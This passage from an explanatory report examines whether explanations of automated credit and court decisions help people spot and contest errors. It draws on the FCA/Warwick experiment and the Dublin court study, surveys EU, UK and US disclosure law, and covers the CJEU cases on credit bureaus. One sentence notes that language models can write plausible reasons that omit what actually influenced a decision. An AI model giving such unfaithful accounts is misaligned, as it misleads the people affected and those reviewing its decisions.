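Leonelli argues that an attribution identifies the inputs that influenced a prediction but doesn't establish that the prediction fits what experts know or respects the norms that apply. Someone has to bring in those standards from outside and compare the decision with them.

The lender described earlier issued 1,000 refusals, 50 of them wrong on the evidence. If it replaced an unreliable explanation method with a perfect one, all 1,000 applicants would receive accurate accounts of how the model had scored them, but 50 of the refusals would still be wrong. To find the wrong ones, somebody would have to check the files against payslips, bank statements and court records, and check the model's estimates against how similar borrowers had repaid.

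## Experiments with people who judge explained decisions

A refused applicant can make part of that check herself. She knows whether she ever missed a payment, and she may notice if the lender has ignored something plainly in her favour. In February 2025, researchers at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial services, and the University of Warwick published an experiment on whether explanations help people do this. They randomly assigned 8,860 UK adults to four types of explanation and had them all judge the same five credit decisions (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025, *Credit where credit is due*).

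### Five applications and four kinds of letter

Participants read a credit card applicant's profile, imagined being the applicant, and treated the facts in the profile as true. They then saw the lender's decision and an explanation of how an algorithm had helped make it. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make mistakes. For each application, participants accepted or challenged the decision and picked a reason from a list. They earned money for every correct judgement.

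The algorithm was a decision tree, which sorts people by a short series of tests. The researchers built it from real credit files to predict whether someone would miss a payment in the next 12 months. It correctly accepted one applicant and correctly rejected another. The other three rejections were mistakes:

- One applicant's data included a debt collection account, although the profile showed that there had never been one.
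- Another applicant earned £180,000 and was using only 11% of the available credit, but the algorithm looked at nothing except debt collection accounts.
- A third earned £280,000, and the algorithm failed to consider income at all.

Participants could verify only the first mistake directly, by comparing the letter with the profile. For the other two, they had to judge whether the algorithm's reasoning made sense.

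One group received the simplest explanation, an overview of the data. It listed every item available to the algorithm, including unused ones, with each item's source and the average for past applicants, but did not explain how the algorithm weighed the items. A second group received a feature list, which covered only the items the algorithm had used, how important each one was, and whether it had helped or hurt the application. The third group's letter added sources and averages to this list. The fourth group's letter also included the exact rule behind the decision.

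The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces some of the letters. For the applicant whom the algorithm correctly rejected, the data overview has six rows, including four debt collection accounts in two years (the average is 0.10) and an income of £21,117 (the average is £43,166). The feature list for the same applicant has one row, debt collection accounts, marked "most important". In the letter to the accepted applicant, the rule is to accept anyone with fewer than 0.5 debt collection accounts and fewer than 0.5 late payments, which in practice means none of either.

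### Results by type of error

The table gives the percentage of correct judgements among people who saw the data overview, and how many percentage points higher or lower the other groups scored. All differences of two points or more are statistically significant.

| Decision | Data overview | Feature list | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
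| Correct rejection | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejection based on a wrong input | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Rejection based on one feature only | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Rejection that ignored a relevant feature | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

More than nine in ten people caught the wrong input whichever letter they received. All four letters included the false entry, so anyone who compared it with the profile could see the problem. This supports the earlier point that an applicant would recognise a stranger's missed payment as soon as the lender showed her its data. The feature list produced a real but minor gain of two points. When the researchers planned the trial, they took five points as the smallest difference worth detecting.

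The other two mistakes were harder to spot, and the more detailed letters made people worse at spotting them. About half of those who saw the data overview challenged the rejection that ignored an income of £280,000, compared with fewer than a third of those who saw the combined letter with the rule. Adding the rule to the combined letter reduced correct judgements from 71% to 59% for the applicant judged on one feature, and from 36% to 31% for the applicant whose income the algorithm ignored.

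In the overview group, 67% of people correctly identified the algorithm's most important feature. People who received the more detailed letters were 16 to 18 percentage points more likely to do so. But they were no better at describing the algorithm's role, which was to flag risky applications for an employee to review. Only 46% of the overview group and 34% of those who saw the rule answered that question correctly.

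The other groups were also more confident than the overview group. In the overview group, 72% felt able to challenge a wrong decision, and the figure was 4 to 6 points higher in the other groups. The share who thought they had enough information was 62% in the overview group and 12 to 16 points higher in the others. A lender that tested its letters only by asking customers how they felt about them would therefore choose the letters that led people to miss more mistakes.

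### Why more detail led to fewer challenges

Belton and colleagues suggest two reasons for these results. The first is that a false entry is easier to spot among fewer entries, which would explain the feature list's small advantage. They point out that this advantage could disappear with an algorithm that uses many features, because the list would then have more columns than the data overview.

Their second hypothesis concerns the mistakes in the algorithm's logic. When a letter explains that logic, people may check whether the algorithm followed it without asking whether the logic is sensible. Someone who reads that the lender rejects people with debt collection accounts, and sees that the applicant has one, may think the matter is settled.

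The comparison between the two combined letters is the best evidence for this second hypothesis, because they differed only in the rule. The comparison with the data overview is harder to interpret, because the other letters added information about the algorithm's logic but also left out the items the algorithm had not used. The overview showed participants the £280,000 income in a table, next to the average for past applicants, while participants who got the other letters had to notice it in the profile. Some of the drop may come from the missing row, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not design the trial to test mechanisms.

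In an earlier study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) compared models whose workings people could see with black-box models. According to *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li, Peters and colleagues, 2026), a review of 107 experiments, the study found that a heavy load of information made it harder for people to spot the model's errors, even when they could predict what the model would do. The FCA trial also found that transparency can make mistakes harder to see, but its results suggest that the amount of information is only part of the reason, because the data overview had the most rows and the people who read it caught the most errors of logic.

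### How far the trial applies to real refusals

The participants judged invented applicants, and the algorithm was far simpler than many that lenders use. A lender could not state a large neural network's rule in one sentence, and a complete list of the network's features might fill several pages. Belton and colleagues also warn that the results could differ for other financial products and other ways of presenting an explanation, such as the charts that often accompany SHAP values.

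The trial had no group that received a decision without an explanation. The researchers thought that asking people to judge a decision with nothing to go on would not be very informative, so they used the data overview as the baseline. The results therefore rank the four explanations but don't show whether any of them is better than a refusal with no explanation.

The overall scores also depend on the mix of cases. Three of the four rejections were wrong, so a participant who challenged every rejection without reading it, and did not challenge the one acceptance, would have scored 80%, almost the same as the overview group's average. Participants clearly read the letters, because only about 6% challenged the correct rejection. But the score for all five decisions is weak evidence of how well people would judge decisions from a lender whose refusals are mostly right.

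The same behaviour can be applied in a rough calculation to the lender described earlier, which made 1,000 refusals, 50 of them wrong. The calculation assumes that the 50 mistakes were divided equally among the three types in the trial. With the data overview, the simpler letter, about 37 of the 50 wrongly refused applicants would challenge, along with 57 of the 950 who were rightly refused. With the combined letter and the rule, the figures would be about 31 and 67. In both cases, at least three in ten challenges would be justified, whereas only one in 20 refusals was wrong, so a challenge would be a good reason to open a review.

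Real challenges would probably be less accurate than those in the trial. Its one correct rejection was an easy case, since the applicant had four debt collection accounts and was using 96% of a small credit limit. Many rightly refused people are much closer to the cut-off and have more reason to think the lender got it wrong. They also want the loan, whereas the participants earned money for being right.

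The trial measures whether people recognise a wrong decision, which is only the first step in contesting it. Participants challenged a decision by clicking once and choosing a reason from a list. A real applicant has to find out where to complain, assemble documents and wait for an answer. Interviews with people who have tried to do this are better evidence on those obstacles.

### When an explanation discourages an appeal

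An explanation can also make people less inclined to contest a decision at all. Researchers from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of November 2026, gives the average answers on seven-point scales:

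| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The intention to appeal fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points, but people who received an explanation still leaned towards appealing. The release reports only averages, so we can't tell how many people changed their minds. Intentions in an imagined case are also weak evidence of what litigants do when an appeal costs money and the ruling affects their lives.

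The researchers attribute the gain in trust to a feeling that the process was fair. Feeling respected was the most important part of that feeling and accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. The evidence for this share is weaker than the evidence for the averages, because the researchers assigned explanations at random but could only measure how respected people felt.

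Henning and Langenbach, in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, also report that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer. But in an online experiment with 929 people, Pfeuffer and co-authors found that whether an AI system had decided in people's favour was the strongest single predictor of whether they considered it fair, trusted it and accepted it. People's complaints or satisfaction are therefore weak evidence of whether a decision was sound.

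It is reasonable to want fewer appeals against correct rulings, since each one takes the loser's time and money, delays the other side and uses the court's capacity. An explanation that helps people accept rulings can prevent these appeals, but it may also persuade someone to accept a wrong ruling that she would have overturned on appeal.

Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, 100 of them wrong, and half of the losers appeal. If explanations cut the appeal rate to 40% for correct and wrong rulings alike, the court hears 90 fewer appeals against correct rulings, and ten more wrong rulings stand. If a wrong ruling that stands does more than nine times as much harm as an unnecessary appeal, the explanations have made things worse overall, even though people trust the court more.

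An explanation that helped people contest decisions would reduce appeals against correct rulings and increase them against wrong ones. We can't tell whether the explanations in the Dublin study did this, because its results don't separate the two kinds of ruling. In the FCA trial, which does separate them, people who saw explanations of the algorithm's logic were as likely to accept the correct rejection as people who saw the data overview, but less likely to challenge two of the three kinds of mistake. If explanations of court rulings have a similar effect, many of the appeals they discouraged should have gone ahead.

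Appeals are valuable partly because they correct errors. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (2025) distinguishes this instrumental value from the intrinsic value of being able to contest a ruling, which respects the litigant's dignity. On the second view, a litigant who appeals and loses still gains something, because the court had to answer her. Fewer appeals would then do some harm even if every ruling were right. But a litigant who understands a ruling and freely decides not to appeal also keeps her dignity, provided that the explanation gave her a fair idea of her chances.

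That condition may not hold. If most of the trust comes from feeling respected, a considerate explanation that misrepresents the system might reassure people as much as an accurate one. Tests of faithfulness suggest this could happen in practice, since language models can write plausible reasons that leave out what influenced the decision. An experiment could test this by giving participants either an accurate or an inaccurate explanation of a wrong decision and comparing how many in each group appeal.

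Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people also need justifications, and expect these to influence whether people accept or contest a decision. This is plausible and fits the FCA result that people who saw the rule often failed to question it. But theirs is a position paper, and a persuasive justification for a bad rule could discourage challenges just as seeing the rule did.

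### What researchers usually measure

Few experiments could detect such an effect, because most measure something else. Of the 107 experiments that Reinhard and colleagues reviewed, 51 measured trust and 37 measured whether people accepted the AI's advice. Thirty-five measured how well people performed a task, and 28 measured the perceived quality of the explanation, including how satisfied people were with it. Only nine measured perceptions of fairness, and seven measured whether people recognised the AI's errors. The review has no category for whether people contested a decision or whether they succeeded.

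The review covers experiments from leading journals and conferences in information systems and human-computer interaction, so it would miss work in other fields, such as law or psychology. Still, the counts show what researchers in these two fields have wanted explanations to achieve. Most of the experiments concern people who use AI as an adviser, such as doctors reading scans or shoppers choosing films. More trust and more accepted advice look like success to a company that sells such a system, but they may also mean that nobody questions the system when it wrongly refuses someone.

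Better task performance can also hide a loss for people affected by an AI system's errors. Reinhard and colleagues note that in some experiments, explanations improved participants' overall performance but made them worse at finding errors. Suppose an AI system gives correct advice in 90 of 100 cases. Without explanations, an employee accepts 78 of the 90 correct recommendations and rejects six of the ten wrong ones, for a total of 84 correct decisions. With explanations, the employee trusts the system more, accepts 86 of the correct recommendations and rejects only three of the wrong ones, for a total of 89. The employer sees an improvement, but seven people now receive a wrong decision because of bad advice, compared with four before.

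### Where explanations helped

Many experiments do find benefits. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis with 4,589 participants, Haag reports that explanations improved people's decisions in some earlier studies, made little difference in others and did harm in the rest. *How explainable AI affects human performance* reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. The maps can help, but they quite commonly have no effect or make people perform worse. Benefits were more common when the task was about the AI than when it was about the image. This gives modest support for using explanations to contest decisions, since people must judge the system's work to do so.

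Some of the most relevant successes involve counterfactual explanations. Reinhard and colleagues report that Lee and Chew (2023) found such explanations reduced overreliance on AI among both experts and laypeople and were suitable for identifying wrong advice. This is probably because counterfactuals lead people to compare two cases and ask whether the difference should matter. The FCA trial did not include counterfactuals, so a letter containing one might still help applicants spot errors of logic.

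Plainer explanations have helped too. In an experiment by Weller and colleagues (2025), people overruled a model to good effect more often when they were given explanations of why it had produced its output. De Brito Duarte and colleagues (2025) found that people tended to rely on AI too much when they had no explanation. The FCA trial did not include a no-explanation comparison, and this finding is a reason not to conclude that a refusal with no explanation would serve applicants better than one with an imperfect explanation.

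In these experiments, the person who read the explanation could usually reject the AI's advice on the spot, so the results apply more to the employee who reviews a complaint than to the applicant who makes it. Knowledge of the subject also seems to matter. Wang and Yin (2021) argue that people need it to make sense of explanations, and Lee and Chew found that it was laypeople who tended to rely too much on the AI. A loan officer who sees that an algorithm ignored an income of £280,000 knows how unusual that is and can ask for the application to be scored again.

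## Legal duties to explain a decision

Where a refused loan applicant lives partly determines whether she gets an explanation and whether a loan officer has to look at her complaint. American lenders must give her their main reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them, but they don't have to reconsider the decision. Lenders in the European Union (EU) may not have to give her reasons until she asks, but for most consumer loans she can now also demand a review.

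### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied throughout the EU since May 2018, places its duties on whoever decides why and how to use a person's data. For a loan, that is normally the lender. Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22(2) allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When a lender relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) entitles the applicant to have a human intervene, to give her point of view and to contest the decision.

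Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't mention an explanation, but Article 15(1)(h) lets anyone who asks obtain meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, its significance and its likely consequences. A recital does mention an explanation of the particular decision, but recitals guide interpretation and aren't binding, so lawyers have disagreed for years over whether the GDPR gives people a right to one. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) conclude in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained* that it does. They argue that courts interpret EU law according to its purpose, which here is to let people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

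They also think that lenders can protect their trade secrets, so an explanation has to make sense of the result without revealing the algorithm. That is hard with a simple model. The loan formula used earlier contains only four numbers, so four applicants with suitably different records could work it out exactly by comparing their data and scores. Fresz and colleagues suggest that new rules may need to address this kind of reverse engineering.

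For the applicant with a stranger's missed payment on file, other parts of the GDPR are more useful than the part about the logic of automated decisions. Article 15 also entitles her to a copy of her data and, if the lender got it from someone else, to any available information about the source. Article 16 entitles her to have errors corrected. These rights apply whether a computer or a person made the decision, but the duties about automated decisions cover only those made "solely" by automated means. A lender whose employee signs off each refusal can therefore argue that those duties don't apply. The courts have to decide how much the employee must do for that argument to succeed.

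Article 22 may soon change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. One amendment would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of three cases in which organisations may make them. The cases are much the same as now, but a lender could use a contract to justify an automated decision even if a person could have made it. Eleven business federations support the change in SPCR's *Joint Business Statement* (2026) because they say the present wording leaves companies unsure what they may do. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, says in *The Digital Omnibus* that the proposal would weaken a key safeguard.

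Member states have so far resisted the change. Their first compromise draft appeared to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), and in June 2026 the federations were still urging governments to reconsider. Governments settled their negotiating position in October, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament has yet to settle its own. Duball (2026), in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, reports that the responsible commissioner hopes Parliament will do so in the first quarter of 2027, but also quotes a parliamentary adviser who expects the talks to take longer. Article 22 stays as it is until the two institutions agree.

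The dispute matters more to people who object to a machine deciding at all than to people who want to contest a decision, because even the federations want to keep the three safeguards in Article 22(3).

### The AI Act and the consumer credit directive

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a more explicit right to an explanation. Article 86 applies to decisions that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk AI system. Annex III of the Act lists most of these systems by purpose, including credit scoring, recruitment and eligibility for public benefits. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation, which the Act calls the deployer, to explain clearly the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

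Article 86 goes further than the GDPR in one important way, because it also covers decisions that an employee makes based on a system's output. A bank that buys its scores from a bureau must explain the decision itself and can't send the applicant to the bureau. But Article 86 doesn't entitle her to a review, a correction or a new decision, so she would need another law for those.

Article 86(3) also makes the right a fallback that applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide it. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that the right doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive has its own right to an explanation. That is persuasive for ordinary consumer loans, but the directive excludes mortgages and loans above €100,000. It also protects only consumers, so it doesn't cover a self-employed plumber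 who borrows to buy a van for work. Article 86 could still help these borrowers if no other EU law gives them an equivalent right.

It is less clear when they could start using it. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement of duties for stand-alone high-risk systems its most consequential change. A compromise text from before the law's adoption set the new date for Annex III systems at 2 December 2027, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Article 86 is in a later chapter than the high-risk duties, on enforcement and remedies, so an applicant could argue that it already applies. A lender could reply that nobody can claim a right about high-risk systems until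 the rules that make a system high-risk take effect.

Member states have had to apply the Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) since 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee approves the result. The consumer can ask the lender for human intervention. As part of this, she can get a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the loan decision.

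Two other provisions further strengthen the directive for a consumer with a false record. Article 18(3) requires a lender to base its assessment on relevant and accurate information about her finances. This gives her a standard of correctness to appeal to, which none of the explanation duties provides. Under Article 19, a lender that rejects an application because of what it found in a credit database must tell her so, even if she doesn't ask. It must also give her the result of the search, details of the database and the categories of data it took into account.

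However, the directive doesn't set out what a review must involve, so an employee could run the same formula on the same false record and confirm the refusal. The applicant's rights come from the national law that puts the directive into effect. The rules are only weeks old, so there is little record of how lenders carry out these reviews.

### The United Kingdom's new rules

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. The duties again fall on the organisation that controls the data, and apply when such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect.

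Under the old rule, an organisation could make these decisions only if it needed them for a contract, had the person's explicit consent or was acting under a law. Article 22B keeps similar restrictions only for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin. For other decisions, an organisation can rely on nearly any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. The safeguards in Article 22C require the organisation to give people information about the decisions it has taken about them, and to enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

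Critics such as the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, say that people have lost a general protection against automated decisions and now have to challenge them one by one after they are made. They also object to Article 22D, which lets ministers define by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to remove a whole class of decisions from the safeguards.

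How much someone has lost depends on the decision. Lenders could often rely on the contract exception before, so a refused borrower is in much the same position now. A job applicant rejected by CV-screening software is worse off, because the employer would have struggled to show that its contract with her required a fully automated rejection. Both have gained something from Article 22C, since the old Article 22 included no duty to give people information, but the new article doesn't specify how detailed that information has to be. People also keep their older rights to request meaningful information about the logic involved, to get a copy of their data and to have it corrected.

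### Reasons and disputes in the United States

American law is older and treats the reasons for a refusal separately from the records behind it. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant a statement of specific reasons, or tell her that she can request one. The duty applies whether an algorithm or a loan officer refused her. Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, requires the statement to give the principal reasons. Telling her that she failed the lender's internal standards or didn't reach the qualifying score is not enough.

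The official commentary on Regulation B also specifies whom lenders can compare an applicant with, which explanation software leaves open. A lender that uses a scoring system can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who only just passed. The commentary also accepts other methods that give substantially similar results.

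The two approved methods can rank the reasons for a refusal differently. Compared with all applicants, the applicant with the false record lost 12 points for the missed payment, 5 for income and 2 for debts. Suppose that applicants who only just pass have an average income of 47.5, debts of 12 and 0.7 missed payments, and so an average score of 45. Compared with them, she lost 7.5 points for income and 4.5 for the missed payment, but gained 2 for debts. The lender could therefore put either income or the missed payment first. With only three inputs it would presumably list both, but if there were hundreds it might well leave one out, because the commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

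Under the commentary, a lender must disclose every factor that was a principal reason for its decision, even if the applicant wouldn't see what the factor has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender needn't explain how or why the factor counted against her. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived there for too short a time.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers the records used to make a decision. If a lender refuses someone even partly because of a credit bureau's report, it must tell her which bureau supplied the report, that she has 60 days to request a free copy, and that she can dispute any errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must give her the score and the main factors that lowered it. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, and must correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it cannot verify. Job applicants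 get better treatment, because an employer must show them the report before rejecting them over it, while there is still time to point out a mistake.

Neither Act obliges the lender to reconsider the loan once the bureau has corrected the report. The right to dispute a report helps only if the investigation is sound, and in Rebecca Sheppard's case three bureaus confirmed a debt that wasn't hers. The dispute procedure also covers only records that passed through a bureau. If the lender mixed up two of its own customers, the mistake won't appear in any bureau report.

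The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has issued guidance on how these duties apply to AI. In 2022 it advised that a lender can't excuse vague reasons by saying that its algorithm is too complex to explain. In 2023 it added that ticking the nearest item on the government's sample form isn't enough if the item doesn't match the real reason. In one of its examples, an algorithm turns down an applicant because of her profession. A lender that told her the reason was insufficient projected income would probably be breaking the law. The CFPB has since become much less willing to issue guidance in general, and withdrew 67 documents in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons doesn't depend on guidance, since both the Act and Regulation B contain it.

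Some states have gone further. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in important decisions, such as those on lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. People can then ask what logic the technology used to produce its output about them and how the business used that output. Businesses must also let people opt out, with some exceptions, including one for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. The rules are of limited use to refused borrowers because California's privacy statute exempts data that federal financial privacy law already covers, which includes much of what a bank holds about them.

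Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, came closest to giving people everything they need to contest a decision. After an adverse decision, the organisation would have had to state its principal reasons, how far the AI system contributed, and the kinds and sources of data the system used. It would also have had to let the person correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. After attempts to rewrite the Act failed, legislators postponed its effective date from February to June 2026. The 2024 text is therefore useful mainly as evidence of what lawmakers then thought people needed, and less as a guide to what Colorado lenders owe them today.

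### The stranger's missed payment and "insufficient income"

Suppose the lender refuses the applicant and writes only that her income is insufficient. This is true in a sense, because the lender would have approved her if her income were 10 higher. But it would also have approved her without the missed payment, which was somebody else's. The table applies the wording of each law to her case, though courts may interpret the laws differently.

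| Duty | Would "insufficient income" satisfy it? | Would she discover the false record? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, logic of the decision | Probably not, as it leaves out how the lender scored her | Only if the lender names the inputs that counted |
| GDPR, copy of her data | No, she must get the data itself | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Doubtful, as the missed payment was just as decisive | Yes, if the lender treats it as a main element |
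| Consumer Credit Directive | Probably not, as she can ask for the logic and its effects | Probably, and sooner if a database search led to the refusal |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Possibly | Not necessarily, unless she also asks for her data |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | No, if the missed payment was a principal reason | She would see a reason such as past delinquency |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | No, the lender must also tell her about the report | Yes, if the record came from a bureau and she asks for the report |

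The duties to hand over data help her most, because she can see at a glance that the missed payment on her record is wrong. But most of these duties apply only if she asks, and a letter about income gives her no reason to ask. The American notice about her credit report and the European notice about database searches are valuable because they reach her without a request and point her to where the mistake is.

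A duty to give reasons can also prompt people to look into a decision. If the lender wrote "past delinquency", she would know something was wrong and could use her right to see the data. A short, rather uninformative reason may therefore be enough for someone to begin contesting a decision, provided it is the right one.

These laws work less well when the lender's mistake is to ignore something in the applicant's favour. In the experiment by the UK's financial regulator, one rejected applicant had an income of £280,000 that the algorithm failed to consider. An American notice would correctly list the principal reasons for the rejection, but it wouldn't mention income, because the algorithm never considered it. The European duties to explain the logic might reveal the omission, but only to a reader who notices that income is missing from the explanation, and most people in the experiment didn't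 notice what was missing.

Finding the record doesn't reverse the refusal. The applicant can have the entry corrected in all three jurisdictions, but the right to a review of the loan decision is much less consistent. The Consumer Credit Directive expressly gives her this right. Under the GDPR and the UK's rules, she can contest a fully automated refusal, but the articles don't specify what the lender must do next. In the US, she would normally have to apply again.

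### Matching explanation methods to the law

These laws don't name the explanation software that engineers need to use to comply. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025) observe that most research on explanation methods focuses on technical measures rather than compliance. Two groups have tried to connect the methods with the legal texts.

Fresz and colleagues took 12 properties of a good explanation from earlier research, such as correctness and compactness, and added five about the process around the explanation. One of the five is whether people can object to a decision or to the explanation itself. They then worked out which properties different areas of European and German law require.

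Under German company law, directors who rely on an outside expert must check whether the advice is plausible. They have to look for wrong assumptions, missing information, and contradictions or errors that a layperson could recognise. Fresz and colleagues would apply the same test when the adviser is an AI system, and they find that a refused loan applicant needs much the same kind of explanation as a director. This suggests that a lender could use one explanation for both the applicant and the employee who reviews her complaint. But a director has to give the expert the company's documents, and so knows what facts the advice should rest on. An applicant who hasn't seen her file would have trouble spotting a wrong assumption about herself.

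They doubt that counterfactual explanations alone are enough, although Wachter and colleagues designed them partly with the GDPR in mind. They would add feature attributions because a counterfactual shows that one feature probably mattered but reveals little else about how the lender reached the decision. In the loan example, SHAP values would make up for a misleading counterfactual about income only if the lender chose the right comparison group. A second counterfactual, about the missed payment, would have worked as well.

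Correctness causes them the most trouble, because the law needs explanations that match the model and most methods can't guarantee that. They recommend running several methods and checking whether the results agree. They admit that agreement doesn't prove an explanation correct and that nobody has an established way to resolve a disagreement. Krishna and colleagues often found such methods in conflict, so a lender that followed this advice would regularly face disagreements and be free to choose the explanation that suited it.

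Fresz and colleagues would also like applicants to learn how confident the model was. This would help applicants close to the cut-off, who have more reason to ask for a second look. However, outsiders can use confidence figures to work out whether a particular person's records were in the training data. Limiting the number of requests would reduce this privacy risk. Overall, they conclude that no current method fully meets the requirements of any area of law they examined.

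In 2026, Sovrano and colleagues scored ten explanation methods against the AI Act. A legal expert on the team decided which properties each provision requires. For Article 86, the expert decided that an explanation must include all the features that influenced the output and no others. It must also be short and stable, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations. Resistance to manipulation counts for half as much. The researchers had already rated every method from 1 to 5 on each property. They divided these ratings by 5, calculated averages for faithfulness, robustness and brevity, and then averaged those three figures.

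For SHAP, the calculation is:

- faithfulness: ratings of 5 and 5, giving 1.0
- robustness: ratings of 4 for stability and 4 for resistance to manipulation, giving 0.8
- brevity: a rating of 3, giving 0.6

The average is 0.80, the highest of the ten. Anchors is second with 0.68. By the same formula, the counterfactual method DiCE scores 0.67 and LIME scores 0.40.

SHAP's lead depends heavily on its stability rating. Sovrano and colleagues rated its stability 4 because attributions are usually stable for a fixed model and input. But when Hwang and colleagues kept both fixed and redrew the comparison sample, the top feature often changed on one credit dataset. If SHAP's stability were rated 1, like DiCE's, its robustness would fall to 0.4 and its total to 0.67, level with DiCE. A lender could avoid much of this instability by fixing the comparison sample. Sovrano and colleagues' rankings held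 up when they varied the legal weights, but they did not vary the ratings.

The calculation also depends on a disputable reading of Article 86, under which an explanation doesn't have to cover the model's full rationale. That reading fits the article's reference to the main elements of a decision. But Fresz and colleagues argue that directors need a correct and complete explanation to reject a decision on the grounds that it relied on a sensitive attribute such as gender. A job applicant who suspects discrimination would need the same. If a court took that view of Article 86, engineers would have to add completeness to the list of properties an explanation must have, and SHAP rates only 3 out of 5 on completeness.

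Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance. The warning is reasonable because Article 86 also requires the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the procedure, which none of the ten methods can do. They analyse only the model and have no data on what the bank's employees did with its output. For the other requirements, an engineer can only guess how much detail a judge will expect, since the AI Act doesn't define the "main elements" of a decision and the GDPR doesn't define "meaningful information".

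## Court and regulator rulings on explanations

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on what EU law means, has clarified parts of the GDPR. It ruled in 2023 on when a credit bureau's score counts as an automated decision, and in 2025 on what a person can learn about such a decision. In both cases a national court had asked it to interpret the GDPR, so it answered the legal questions and returned the dispute to that court.

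### When a score is itself the decision

The 2023 case began when a lender refused a German applicant a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete allegedly wrong entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the banks make the decisions and that it only gives them information.

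For decades, SCHUFA had told applicants that it supplied a non-binding probability and that the decision was the bank's. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) describes how people who couldn't get a loan, a phone contract or a flat were sent back and forth between the bank and SCHUFA.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that an automated credit score is an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could demand the logic behind the score only from the bank, which doesn't know it, and SCHUFA, which does, would not have to disclose it.

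Suppose a credit bureau calculated the score of 35 in the earlier loan example, and the bank refuses everyone below 45. The bank then draws strongly on the score, so the applicant can ask the bureau to explain it. Her right to an explanation is less clear if a loan officer first reads her payslips and sometimes lends to people who score 35. The applicant can't see what the officer did, and the court didn't say how she could prove that the score was decisive.

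### A phone contract for €10 a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, shows how long a person can spend trying to get an explanation. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her credit standing as too low. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment to her. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

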